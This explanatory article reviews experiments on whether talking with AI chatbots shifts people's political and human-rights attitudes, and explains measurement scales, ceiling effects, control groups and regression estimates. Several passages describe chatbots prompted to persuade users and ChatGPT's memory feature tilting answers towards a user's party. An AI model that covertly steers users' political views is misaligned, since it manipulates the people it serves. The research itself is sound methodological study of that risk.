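# Do people's political and human-rights attitudes shift after they interact with an AI that expresses particular values?

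## What does the question mean, and why is it tested by experiment?

Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists study whether people's political and moral opinions change after they talk with an AI system. Much of this research follows the same basic procedure. For example, a person might read the statement "Gun laws should be stricter" and rate their agreement at 40 on a slider from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They then exchange written messages with an AI about gun laws for some minutes and rate the same statement again on a new slider, this time at 46.

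Those numbers are invented, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this procedure with almost 77,000 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with statements about British politics, talked with an AI for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

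The slider measures an attitude, which is how far a person favours or opposes something, by recording how much they agree with a sentence. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text how to write replies, as do ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Before the conversation starts, researchers can give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. With a few different sentences in that prompt, the same model can give opposite opinions to two people whose chat windows look identical.

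The six-point change in the gun-law example is not enough to show that the AI had an effect. The person may have moved because they spent nine minutes thinking about guns, or their answer may vary each time they set the slider. Researchers therefore compare the change with that in a control group, whose members get no AI, an unrelated chat or a neutral text. They decide who goes into which group by chance, which is called random assignment. In one of the experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three policy topics. They then randomly assigned them an AI that tried to persuade them, a video of a real person explaining a position, or an unrelated video.

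### Three ways in which an AI can express values

An AI can express values because someone has instructed it to persuade. In the British trials, the system prompt gave the model a predetermined stance and one of eight strategies for persuading the user to adopt it. The simplest version read "Be as persuasive as you can." Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes a similar trial from the months before the 2024 US presidential election. About 2,300 participants rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained their preference in writing. The researchers gave each explanation to a chatbot that had been randomly assigned to support Trump or Harris, and the chatbot then talked with the participant for about six minutes.

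A model can also have a slant, a consistent lean in what it writes, without being instructed to change anyone's mind. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 participants talked for ten minutes with a chatbot whose system prompt told it to answer as a typical member of the party they opposed. The prompt named the party but scripted no positions, and participants were asked to learn how the other side thinks about environmental policy. A slant can also involve values. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) examines conversations that frame an issue in terms of values. Its 336 participants each talked with one of three chatbots and rated their preferred level of defence spending on an eight-point scale before and after the conversation.

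The default model is the model as its maker released it, with no instruction to persuade or take a side. Any lean it has comes from the text it learned from and the company's later work on how it answers. Such a lean can be hard to see. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 Americans who put election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Two other AI models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, only two made an outright recommendation. Where answers did show partisan differences, these seemed to come from what the text emphasised.

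A finding about one of these arrangements does not carry over to the others. Trials in which an AI is told to persuade show what a model can do when someone directs it to that end. A large effect in those trials would not prove that ordinary use changes anyone's attitudes, since a default model mostly answers whatever the user asks. A null result for a default model would also leave open the possibility that a campaign could shift attitudes by giving the same model a new system prompt. The effect of a slanted model that has not been told to persuade is harder to predict. It should be weaker because the model is not arguing for a position, but readers who don't notice any attempt to persuade them may also resist less.

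Default models also differ from persuasive chatbots in their audience. Ethan Porter, a political scientist cited in Smithsonian magazine, expects that it will be very hard to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments, whereas people already choose to use default models. In a persuasion trial, researchers know the target position from the start, so they can tell whether someone has moved towards it. With a default model, however, they must first establish where it leans on each issue. It also matters which version of the model they examine. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that most audits query models through code, while the public uses commercial products that add the company's own instructions, search tools and stored information about the user.

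### Three kinds of attitude

"Political and human-rights attitudes" also covers several things. Studies most often measure views on contested policies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* includes the statement "Illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition at state ..." and another about raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. People disagree about statements like these, which are specific enough that a new fact about costs or consequences could reasonably change someone's answer.

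People who disagree about college tuition may well accept the same broad human-rights principles. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, holds that no one shall be subjected to torture and that everyone may seek asylum from persecution. If people already rate their agreement with these principles near 100 on the slider, an AI that agrees with them has almost no room to raise that rating, while an AI that disagrees has a lot of room to lower it.

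Ranking personal values is more abstract still. People order values such as security, freedom, tradition and care for others by importance, without considering any policy. A slider lets people agree more with everything at once, but in a ranking one value can move up only if another moves down, so every change is a trade-off.

A person's policy views can change while their values and their belief in human rights stay the same. After a chat about housing shortages, for example, someone might want the country to admit fewer asylum seekers but still believe that persecuted people have a right to seek refuge, and still rank freedom above security. A change in values would have wider effects, since a person who came to put security above freedom might revise their opinions on policing, surveillance and borders together. So researchers can't infer much about human-rights attitudes from a shift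 on the minimum wage, or about policy views from an unchanged opinion on torture.

Some trials record related outcomes that fit none of these kinds. Ratings of Trump or Harris are opinions of a candidate. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* measures warmth towards the other party on a 0-to-100 "thermometer". This warmth reflects affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust of the other political side, which can fall even if people agree with that side no more than before.

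### Why a comparison of users with non-users fails

A cheaper study would ask a few thousand people whether they use chatbots for politics and what their opinions are, then compare the opinions of those who do with those who don't. It would not need chat windows or control groups.

People choose whether to use AI, and those who do differ from other people in ways that bear on their politics. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 17% of the youngest respondents in its international survey used chatbots for news each week, against 5% of the oldest. So did 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right, compared with 10% of all respondents. The institute attributes the higher use at the extremes to a tendency for people there to be more interested in news. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, based on a US poll of registered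 voters, found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to ask chatbots for political information. If a survey showed that chatbot users hold stronger views than other people, they might well have held those views before they started using chatbots.

Statistical adjustment helps only partly. An analyst can compare users and non-users of the same age and interest in news, but cannot adjust for something nobody recorded. For example, a person might ask a chatbot about abortion because their opinion on it is already wavering. An analyst who didn't know this would attribute to the chatbot a change that began before the conversation.

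People also influence what the AI writes to them. In the ChatGPT audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project had each participant send the same questions twice with the product's memory on, so that it could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. According to the project's preliminary analysis, answers with memory on moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. That is a very small shift, though individual answers could shift much more. One Democrat asked about Michigan's Senate race and named the protection of democracy as the main concern. ChatGPT's answer scored a neutral 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3, the Democratic end of the scale, and recommended the Democratic candidate. Even a small tilt complicates a comparison of users with non-users, because if regular users agree with ChatGPT, some of that agreement may come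 from ChatGPT adapting to them.

Logs of real conversations do not solve the problem either. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million conversations and warns against reading them as "off-the-shelf attitude data". Most political messages state no position, and the logs come from unusual groups: people who agreed to the release of their chats in order to use a service, visitors to a site for comparing models, and users who chose to make a conversation public. The logs also do not measure the same person's attitude before and after the conversation, which the question requires.

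With random assignment, chance rather than the participant decides who talks to the AI. The two groups therefore contain, on average, the same mix of ages, parties, habits and private doubts, including traits that no one thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups comes either from the AI or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger. However, the researchers also decide that the conversation will happen and what it will be about, so their result describes people who have had such a conversation. Surveys are needed to find out how many people have one in ordinary life.

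### How many people use AI for political information

Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election-related information depend heavily on the survey question. The Algorithms+Elections Project puts the range at 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a mid-October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In it, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, which is equivalent to about 20 million people nationally. A local news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71% were checking something they had heard elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

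More people count as users when the question is worded more loosely. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covers news in general and found that 15% of US adults got some from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Heavy reliance is rarer, at 7% in a Gallup poll that asked who relied on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, cited in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026).

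Many more people see AI text without looking for it. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes, and 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Most of these summaries presumably have nothing to do with politics, but they also reach people who don't use chatbots, who make up 51% of US adults according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*.

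When people do bring politics to an AI, they seldom want a debate. Zu found political content in 3.9% of the logged conversations, mostly requests for information, drafts or help with documents. Political scientist Jonathan Nagler classed 5% to 18% of the queries in his datasets as political, according to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026). He also found that users asked for facts far more often than for judgements. The usual exchange is therefore closer to a question like "When is the election?" than to a nine-minute conversation about gun laws. If a default model has a political lean, it would reach most people through the model's choice of facts and emphasis.

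Whether a shift in attitudes matters depends on its direction as much as its size. A one-point shift on a 100-point slider would be too small to notice in one person, but it could affect a close election if 20 million people shifted the same way. If the AI's answers instead moved Democrats and Republicans further towards their own sides, the average might not change even though the two groups were further apart.

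## How are these attitudes measured, and where do people start?

How far an AI can move people's attitudes, and in which direction, depends partly on where those attitudes start. Belot and Briscese (2023), in *Reducing Polarization on Abortion, Guns and Immigration*, recorded these starting points in an experiment that involved no AI. In April 2022 they asked 2,507 Americans about immigration, gun laws, abortion and human rights. They then offered each person up to three recordings, none much longer than a minute, of other Americans who held the opposite view on one of the policies. Participants answered every question on a slider from 0 to 10, so starting points on policies and on rights are easy to compare.

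### The three policy questions

The immigration slider completed the sentence "Legal immigrants in the United States today" with "burden the country by taking jobs, health care and housing" at 0 and "strengthen the country through hard work and talent" at 10. On the second slider, respondents rated current US gun laws from "too strict" (0) to "too lenient" (10). On the third, they indicated whether abortion should be illegal (0) or legal (10) in most cases. The same three sliders appear in *Survey 6* (2024), the questionnaire for a July 2024 follow-up.

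On all three, 10 is the end that American liberals tend to favour. An AI with a consistent liberal slant would therefore push all three answers up, and one with a conservative slant would push them down. Before anyone heard a recording, the answers looked like this:

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Average distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal immigrants (10 = strengthen the country) | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
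| Gun laws (10 = too lenient) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Abortion (10 = legal in most cases) | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the mean. If answers were spread evenly along the slider, it would be about 3.2, which is close to the figures for immigration and gun laws. The figure for abortion is higher because about 18% of people chose 0 and 25% chose 10, the two ends of the slider. Much of the abortion mean of 5.6 therefore comes from people with strong and opposite views, rather than from people who mildly prefer legal abortion.

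On immigration, 25% of respondents chose 10 and about 23% gave a score below 5. People were least divided on gun laws, where about 60% leaned towards "too lenient", 23% leaned towards "too strict" and about 16% chose the exact middle.

Answers like these have room to move in both directions. An AI that argues for legal abortion could raise the scores of the three quarters of the sample who started below 10, and one that argues against it could lower the scores of everyone except the 18% at 0. A lack of room on the slider therefore can't explain a finding of no average change on these questions.

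The wording limits what we can conclude from a change in someone's answer. The immigration question covers only legal immigrants and asks about their effect on the country. Someone could move from 4 to 7 after an AI described how many immigrants work in hospitals, and still want the government to admit fewer people. A 5, the middle of the slider, also means different things on different questions. On gun laws, it means that current laws are about right, which is a definite opinion. On immigration, it could come from someone who has no opinion or from someone who thinks that immigrants work hard but also make housing scarcer.

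Belot and Briscese chose these policies because earlier Ipsos polls had shown wide gaps between the parties. In 2019, 75% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans thought abortion should be legal in most or all cases. In 2017, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans wanted much stricter gun laws. 62% of Republicans and about 25% of Democrats wanted the country to let in fewer immigrants. With gaps this large, two AI studies could have quite different average baselines just because one recruited more Democrats.

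Baselines also go out of date. Less than three months after the survey, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and Congress passed a gun-control bill in the same week. The gun slider is especially sensitive to such events because its question is about current laws. A person who had wanted exactly the measures in that bill could move from 7 to 5 once it became law, without changing their view of what the law should be. The averages from April 2022 are therefore a poor baseline for people who talk to an AI today, so researchers need to take a new one from their own participants.

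### Human rights and the ceiling effect

For the human-rights questions, Belot and Briscese started from the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and took the 14 shortest, to keep the survey brief. In a pilot, a representative sample of 325 Americans rated these statements from 0 to 10 without learning where they came from. The researchers then kept the five with the most agreement, which they defined as the largest share of scores above 7 or below 3. They also checked that Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on them. The five statements were:

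- on slavery, that "no one shall be held in slavery or servitude" and that all forms of slavery and the slave trade are forbidden;
- on property, that "no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his property";
- on assembly, that everyone has a right to gather peacefully and to form associations;
- on personal safety, that "everyone has the right to life, liberty and security of person";
- on culture, that everyone may freely take part in cultural life, enjoy the arts and share in the benefits of science.

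In the main survey, more than 80% of respondents scored each of these statements 8 or more out of 10. Most people could therefore raise their answer by at most two points, a limit researchers call a ceiling effect. For example, if a group started from a hypothetical average of 9.2 on the slavery statement, complete agreement would raise it by only 0.8, or 8 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

If people talk to an AI that supports human rights and their scores stay the same, there are at least two possible explanations. The AI may have had no influence, or people may have become more committed to a right they had already rated at 10, the top of the scale. Careless answers can also lower scores near the top. A person who fully agrees can only err downwards, by stopping the slider a little short, so scores may fall on the second rating even if nobody has changed their mind. One reason to include a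 control group is that its scores would fall too.

Agreement started near the ceiling partly because Belot and Briscese chose principles that almost everyone shared, since they planned to tell listeners that the speakers shared them too. This doesn't show that every human right starts at 9 out of 10, because the five statements don't include the right to seek asylum or the ban on torture, and respondents might have been less united on those.

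General wording also makes agreement easier. Opponents of abortion can endorse a right to "life, liberty and security of person" with the fetus in mind, and supporters with the pregnant woman in mind. The same 2,507 people widely agreed on this principle but split into two groups on abortion. An experiment that asked how a right applies in a disputed case would probably find lower initial agreement and more room for change.

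By contrast, researchers who study AI persuasion often choose issues on which attitudes have room to change. For the first of their British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten issues on which the public was only moderately supportive, so that answers could rise or fall. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, went further and used 60 issues on which those trials had already produced relatively strong effects. These choices make sense for comparing chatbots or warning labels, since differences are hard to detect when nobody changes their answer. But the average effects from such studies would overstate how much an AI could raise agreement with a principle that most people already rate at 8 or more.

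### Firmness

The mean can stay the same while individual answers change, even when respondents have plenty of room to move on the scale. If one respondent moved from 3 to 4 on the abortion slider and another moved from 8 to 7, their mean would stay at 5.5. A researcher who looked only at the mean would report no change, even though both respondents would hold less extreme views than before.

Belot and Briscese capture this with a second measure, firmness, which is the distance of an answer from the middle of the scale:

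firmness = |answer − 5|

The vertical bars mean that direction doesn't count, so answers of 3 and 7 both have a firmness of 2. Firmness runs from 0 at the exact middle of the scale to 5 at either end. The first invented respondent's firmness falls from 2 to 1 and the second's from 3 to 2, so the average falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If they had moved outwards instead, to 2 and 9, the mean answer would still have been 5.5, but average firmness would have risen to 3.5.

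Firmness alone can miss a change of mind. A person who moves from 3 to 7 has changed sides, but their firmness is 2 both times. A fall in firmness also doesn't show that an AI has made people more moderate in general. If an AI argues for legal abortion and everyone at 2 moves to 4, firmness falls because these people started on the other side. The same AI might move people from 7 to 9 and raise their firmness. Researchers need both measures and the direction in which the AI argued.

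*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured division by the standard deviation of answers and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Both are slightly different from firmness. If an entire sample moved from 5 to 9, firmness would rise from 0 to 4, but the standard deviation would stay at zero because everyone would still agree. The gap between the parties could also shrink while individuals remained as extreme as before, if some Democrats and some Republicans swapped sides.

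### What happened after people listened

Participants could skip the recordings, but 69% said they had listened to all three and about 18% said they had listened to two. Afterwards, about 10% said their views had changed, a similar share for each policy. Those who reported no change could give a reason. On abortion, 52% of them said they already knew the arguments and 40% said they had not found them convincing. The answers on immigration and gun laws were similar.

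The overall distribution hardly moved. The means for immigration and gun laws stayed at 6.6 and 6.4, and the mean for abortion fell from 5.6 to 5.5. But the people who reported a change had moved quite far, by an average of 2.0 to 2.7 points depending on the policy and experimental group, which is equivalent to 20 to 27 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

The mean attitude was likely to change little, because each participant heard someone from the opposite side. Opponents of legal abortion heard a recording in favour of it, and supporters heard one against it. If both recordings had been equally persuasive, opponents would have become more supportive and supporters less so, and much of the change would have cancelled out. An AI with a single slant would push everyone the same way, so its influence would be easier to see in the mean.

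The survey's before-and-after comparison is also hard to interpret because only people who said their view on a policy had changed saw that policy's slider a second time. The analysis includes all 2,507 respondents and counts everyone else as not having moved.

This would miss any shift that people did not notice or did not want to admit. If nine in ten listeners drifted half a point towards the speaker but sincerely reported no change, the data would show zero for all of them, although the true average shift would be nearly half a point. The procedure also removes the random differences that appear when people set the same slider twice, so the two distributions look more alike than they would if everyone had answered again. It also depends on people's willingness to say that they changed their mind, which may reflect what they think the researchers want to hear. So the 10% figure is better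 evidence of how many people noticed and reported a change than of how many changed.

AI experiments usually ask all participants the same question twice. Hewitt and colleagues asked 4,088 Americans to give their views on policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after talking with an AI. Among those who discussed US political issues with it, 44% said the conversation had changed their views, and individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction. The comparable average for Belot and Briscese's listeners is about 0.35.

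The 0.94 and the 0.35 measure different things, so they don't show that an AI moves people almost three times as far as a recorded voice. The 0.94 includes small changes that people were unaware of and some random variation in where they put the slider, while the 0.35 excludes most of both. The 44% is also easier to reach than the 10%, because Hewitt and colleagues asked whether views had changed on any of several proposals, while Belot and Briscese asked about one policy at a time.

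### Did shared human-rights views make people less extreme?

Belot and Briscese also asked about rights because they expected people to be more open to a speaker's views if they knew they had something in common with the speaker. Before the recordings, they told a random third of the sample that the speakers had rated the same five human-rights statements between 9 and 10 on average. Another third read a similar message about rules of etiquette, such as waiting one's turn in a line and saying "please". The remaining third, the control group, read neither message.

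The human-rights message had no detectable effect on how much people listened or on how far their views moved on average. It lowered firmness on abortion by 0.064 points relative to the control group, after accounting for where each group started, or about 0.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The differences in firmness on immigration and gun laws were too small to distinguish from chance.

Even the abortion result comes mostly from control-group members becoming slightly more extreme, which could itself be chance. Their firmness rose by about 0.040 points after the recordings, while firmness in the human-rights group fell by about 0.024. The etiquette message, which reminded people about saying "please", worked at least as well as the message about slavery and liberty, with a difference of 0.079 points on abortion. Human rights therefore probably had no special power to bring people together,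 and any common ground may have been enough.

Belot and Briscese call their overall message encouraging, and they report that the effect on abortion came from people who started with more extreme views. That breakdown is hard to rely on because its table includes only 428 people with extreme views on abortion (scores of 0 to 2 or 8 to 10), although more than 1,000 respondents had chosen 0 or 10. The selective second question is also a problem, because a friendly message about the speaker could have made people more willing to report a change without making them more willing to change.

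### Other scales

Hackenburg and colleagues used scales from 0 to 100, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. On these scales, a person who becomes slightly more favourable can record a shift of 3 or 4 points, which a whole-number slider from 0 to 10 would miss because each of its steps equals ten points. The difference matters less for group averages, which will still pick up a small change if a few people on the coarser slider are close enough to the next number to move to it.

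Both teams also asked three questions about each issue and averaged the answers. A single answer contains some random error, from a misread word or a slip of the mouse. If the errors in the three answers are independent, averaging cuts the typical error by about 42%, so researchers can detect a smaller effect with the same number of people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 for their three questions. This statistic measures how consistently people answer a set of questions and has a maximum of 1. With three questions, a value of 0.90 implies an average correlation of about 0.75 between pairs of answers.

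A very high alpha can mean that a scale's questions are redundant. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants rated health topics such as raw milk and fluoride in water on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. Alpha was 0.97, which suggests that people treated the three pairs of words as almost the same question. The researchers measured support for restrictive policies separately, with statements such as one about limiting the sale of raw milk. This was sensible because someone can think raw milk is harmful and still believe that adults should be free to buy it.

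Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used a slider with six positions: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. It had no midpoint because the researchers wanted each of their 403 American participants to take a side, so that the AI could argue for the other one. A person with no opinion had to choose 40 or 60, and the smallest change they could make later was 20 points. If they moved between 40 and 60, they would appear to have switched sides even if they had been undecided all along.

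Liu and colleagues rescored the slider answers so that higher numbers meant closer to the AI's position, and the average rose from 25.4 to 35.8. No one can move by less than 20 points on this slider, so the average combines people who moved at least that far toward the AI's position with others who stayed where they were or moved away. After rescoring, everyone starts at 0, 20 or 40, with more room to move up than down. Some of the rise could come from people setting the slider differently the second time, even if the conversation hadn't persuaded them. We can't tell how much, because the experiment had no group without a persuasive conversation.

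| Study | Scale | Questions averaged | Midpoint | Smallest step on one question, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belot and Briscese | 0 to 10 | 1 | Yes | 10 |
| Hewitt and colleagues | 0 to 10 | 1 | Yes | 10 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0 to 100 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* | Six points between opposite words | 3 | No | 20 |
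| Liu and colleagues | Six positions from 0 to 100 | 1 | No | 20 |

Participants can also write the statement themselves. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,983 US adults to choose an issue that mattered to them and describe their position. An LLM summarised each description, and participants corrected the summary if necessary, then rated their agreement with it before and after a conversation with an AI. This guarantees that people are asked about an issue they care about. It probably also creates a ceiling, because most people will agree strongly with a summary of their own opinion, leaving little room for an AI that takes their side to raise their rating.

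Putting every result on a 0-to-100 scale makes the sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't remove these differences in wording and room to move. Some researchers instead divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so the result also depends on how much the answers vary. A one-point shift on Belot and Briscese's gun slider is 0.32 standard deviations, while the same shift on abortion is 0.26 because answers on abortion vary more. On a human-rights statement where nearly everyone agrees, the standard deviation might be only 1.5 (an invented figure). A one-point shift would then be 0.67 standard deviations, about twice the figure for guns, even though people had moved the slider the same distance.

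## How can an experiment tell that the AI caused a change?

Suppose that 200 people rate US gun laws on a slider from 0 (too strict) to 10 (too lenient), talk with an AI that argues for stricter laws, and rate the laws again. Their average goes up by 0.6 points. A control group of 200 people rates the laws twice without talking with the AI, and its average goes up by 0.2 points. If both groups started from the same average, the AI raised people's ratings by about 0.4 points. Researchers call this difference the treatment effect.

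### The standard design

In their British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues added several steps around the two ratings and the conversation. Before the baseline questions, participants passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, gave basic facts about themselves and received an issue at random. They then explained their attitude in a text box and were randomly assigned to their next task. After the final questions, they explained any change, rated the conversation and were told in a debrief what the study was about.

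The baseline question shows whether one group happened to start out more favourable than the other. Researchers have to ask it before the conversation, or the AI could already have influenced the answer. Because participants are assigned to groups at random, researchers can read differences between the groups as effects of the treatment "plus some random noise", in the words of EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists.

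Researchers try to make the groups' interactions differ in only one respect. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared warning labels, the server that ran their chatbot received no information about which label a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to the label. Researchers also repeat the first question word for word at the end, because new wording could by itself change the answers. Both groups answer the repeated question after a similar interval, so a news story that broke during the study would affect both.

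The debrief comes last because it would give away the study's purpose. It protects participants, who may have just heard one-sided or false claims, but it does not help identify the cause of a change. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK gave their views on feminism, most of them before and after a spoken conversation with an LLM. The researchers then told participants which system prompts the study had used, warned them that LLMs can give inaccurate information, and offered further reading. If researchers survey people again weeks later, the debrief may influence those answers.

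### Why the AI group's own change is not enough

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that studies treat a change in attitude as strong evidence of persuasion "whether measured within-person or across groups". But a within-person change is much weaker evidence without a control group.

Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the average, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean. Every answer contains some chance, such as a passing mood or a misread word, and people at the ends of the slider are more likely than others to be there partly by chance. Suppose that the average answer is 6.4 and that the correlation between first and second answers is 0.9, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicts the second perfectly. If answers are equally spread out both times, the expected second answer is

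second answer = 6.4 + 0.9 × (first answer − 6.4)

Without any AI, people who started at 2 would rise to an average of 2.44 the second time, and people who started at 10 would fall to 9.64.

These drifts cancel out across the whole sample, but not if researchers look only at opponents of a policy or if the AI always argues against the participant's first answer. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst had the AI always argue against the first answer and used no control group, so any drift towards the middle would have counted as persuasion.

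Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report this kind of pattern in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, from an experiment on a Canadian federal election. They asked supporters of Mark Carney to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote, before and after a conversation with a pro-Carney chatbot. Those who started below 100 rose by 5.4 points, while those who started at 100 fell by 1.2. Drift in people's answers could produce both changes, because people at 100 can only go down. When the researchers compared randomly assigned groups, the effect among all Carney supporters was only 0.45 points under the main version of the prompt, too small to distinguish from zero.

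People also answer inconsistently without noticing. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked Americans the same policy questions twice within one survey, and 30% of the answers changed. Some respondents had read new information in between, but in half of the cases where an answer changed, the respondent said their view had stayed the same. In another 11%, they reported a change in the opposite direction from the one their answers showed.

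Random changes in people's answers don't shift the average answer, but they inflate any measure of change that ignores direction. On a slider with a standard deviation of 3.2 and a correlation of 0.9 between first and second answers, people would move by an average of about 1.1 points in either direction even if nothing had influenced them (assuming the changes follow a bell curve). The average movement of 0.94 points that Hewitt and colleagues found after conversations with an AI therefore isn't enough to show that the AI had an effect. Their evidence of an effect comes from the comparison with a control group.

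Finally, answering the first question may affect the second answer. It could start people thinking about an issue they had ignored, or make them want to appear consistent, which McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, call the "opinion anchor". A control group that answers both questions is open to the same influence. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, note that the average effect of answering the first question may plausibly be the same in every group. If so, comparing the groups cancels it out.

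### What the control group does

The simplest control group does nothing between the two questions. Any difference between the groups then reflects the whole experience of using a chatbot, spending several minutes on the issue and reading what the AI wrote. This is enough to show whether such conversations have any effect, but not which part of the experience caused it.

Hewitt and colleagues had a quarter of their participants chat about travel with the same AI models. Six of the study's twelve topics concerned how chatbots should behave, so using a chatbot might in itself have changed people's views. The travel chat rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show whether thinking about the policy alone would have changed their views just as much. To address that possibility, Frantzi and colleagues asked their control group to record a short spoken statement of their own views on feminism.

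A neutral text gives the control group something to read for a similar length of time, without any argument about the issue. The unrelated video in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* had much the same purpose. The study also used a video of a person arguing for the policy, to test whether an AI persuades people better than a human does. In its first experiment, the chatbot and the human video each raised support by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale compared with the unrelated video. With only those two groups, the researchers would have found no difference and might have concluded that the AI had no effect.

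Some teams compare two AIs that argue for opposite sides, as Lin and colleagues did with their pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots. If each chatbot moves people by two points in its own direction, the final averages will be four points apart. The larger gap is easier to detect, but it can't show how much each chatbot contributed.

| Comparison group | What the difference from the AI group measures |
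|---|---|
| No task | The whole experience of using an AI and thinking about the issue |
| Unrelated chat | Discussing this issue with the AI, beyond using a chatbot |
| Neutral text or unrelated video | The conversation, beyond time spent reading or watching |
| Stating one's own views | What the AI adds to thinking about the issue alone |
| Persuasive video of a person | Whether the AI persuades more than that video |
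| AI arguing for the other side | The combined pull of both AIs |

The choice of control group matters most when the expected effect is small. A default model might shift people's attitudes by only a point or two on a 0-to-100 scale, and a few minutes of thinking about the issue could plausibly shift them as much.

People can also act as their own controls. The 53 participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements and four with a control agent. Comparing each person's responses across the two conditions keeps differences between people from affecting the result, so a study needs far fewer participants. But a conversation about one scenario may affect how someone judges the next, which researchers call carryover.

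Liu and Zhang work out what carryover does in the simplest case, in which everyone goes through both conditions and chance decides the order. If researchers average the results from the two periods, they get

estimate = true effect + (carryover gap ÷ 2)

The carryover gap is the difference in average carryover between people who had the control condition first and people who had the treatment first. With a true effect of 0.4 and a gap of −0.2, the estimate would average 0.3 no matter how many people took part. A statistical test for the gap offers little protection against this error, because under mild conditions it is less likely to detect a gap than an ordinary comparison of groups is to detect a treatment effect of the same size.

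### Estimating the effect

Researchers usually estimate the treatment effect with a regression, which finds the line that best predicts people's final answers:

final answer = a + b × group + c × baseline answer + error

"Group" is 1 for people who interacted with the AI and 0 for the control group. The treatment effect is b, c shows how strongly baseline answers predict final ones, and a is a constant. The error is the difference between a person's actual final answer and the predicted one.

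Suppose the AI group starts at 6.5 and ends at 6.88, while the control group starts and ends at 6.3. The final averages differ by 0.58, but the AI group was already 0.2 ahead. If c is 0.9, the regression subtracts 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and gives an effect of 0.40. Subtracting each person's first answer from their second would give 0.38, because that is the same as setting c to exactly 1, which leaves out the drift back towards the average.

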